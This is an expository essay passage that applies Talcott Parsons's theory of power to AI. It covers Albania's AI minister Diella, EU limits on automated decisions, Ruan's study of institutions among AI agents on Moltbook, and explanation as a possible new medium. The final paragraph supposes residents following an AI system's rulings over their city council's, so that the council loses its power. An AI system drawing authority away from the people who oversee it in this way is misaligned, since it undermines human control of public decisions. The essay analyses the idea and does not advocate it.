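Parsons's definition of power doesn't require the holder to be human. Cities, churches and companies hold power in his sense. An AI system would hold it too if people accepted that it was entitled to impose obligations on them and expected a penalty for refusing.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (deciding what people take as fact), narrative (shaping how they interpret it), authoritative and physical. Parsons would have called economic power money, epistemic and narrative power influence, and physical power force. Only authoritative power matches his definition of power, and it is the kind that AI systems have least of. If many people believe a chatbot, it has a great deal of influence, but it cannot impose an obligation on any of them.

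At present, an AI system that issues binding decisions does so under the authority of a human institution. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as a minister in charge of public tenders. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so a firm that loses a tender still owes obedience to the Albanian state. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. European data protection law also tends to limit independent machine authority by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal effects on them.

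Parsons thought that authority also binds whoever has it, as it binds the tax director. A city can impose rules on an AI system and switch it off, but it isn't clear that the system owes anybody anything. If it doesn't, obligations would run only from Clara to the machine, and power would no longer circulate there as money does. The usual solution is to make a person or an organization answer for the system, and the power then belongs to them.

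Two recent papers apply Parsons to AI, though more to relations among AI agents than to institutions that govern people. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, examined the agents that run on software called OpenClaw, many of which have accounts on Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered AI agents. He matched each of Parsons's media to a counterpart: small automatic payments for money, reputation scores for influence, certificates that an agent follows human values for value commitments, and rules written into self-executing contracts for power. He then looked for twelve exchanges between these media that Parsons's theory would require. None was working, though three existed in an early form. No body could make binding rulings for the agents or certify that an authority was legitimate. The network had some enforcement but no way to appeal, which Ruan compares to a city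 with police but no courts.

So by Parsons's definition these agents have no power over one another, at least on Ruan's count. Ruan calls the scheme a heuristic, and the scores depend on his judgement of what counts as a working institution. His counterpart for power is also a problem, because if a contract executes itself and an agent can't disobey it, Parsons would have called that compulsion. Testing Parsons's definition would take agents that could break a rule but choose not to because they accept it.

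Ruan's design puts human values at the top, so that any authority among the agents would come from people. He says this could fail through what he calls media contagion, in which one medium takes over the work of another. His example is Meta's purchase of Moltbook, which risks letting money govern a place where agents were supposed to gain standing by reputation. In that case too, a company would gain the power. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) uses Parsons similarly and says that nobody had applied his scheme directly to the design of multi-agent systems before. It assigns Parsons's functions to the parts of a platform called NetX. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, so the two papers are probably not independent.

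People might also come to accept, more gradually, that AI systems are entitled to decide. *Mind the Gap!* (2023) applies Luhmann's theory of media to *explainable AI*, software that gives reasons for a machine's decisions. The paper suggests that machine explanations could develop into a new medium, and that algorithms might then take over some of the functions of the older media. Suppose Clara grows used to getting a clear, polite reason for every decision, and finds that the reasons are usually sound. She may begin to accept decisions because the system made them, and care less about which office uses it.

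Residents' acceptance of the system's right to decide would be hard to tell from trust in the city, because the system and the city would almost always agree. The difference would show only if they disagreed. If the council withdrew a ruling and most residents kept following the system's version because they thought the system had the better right to decide, the system would have power in Parsons's sense, and the council would have lost it.
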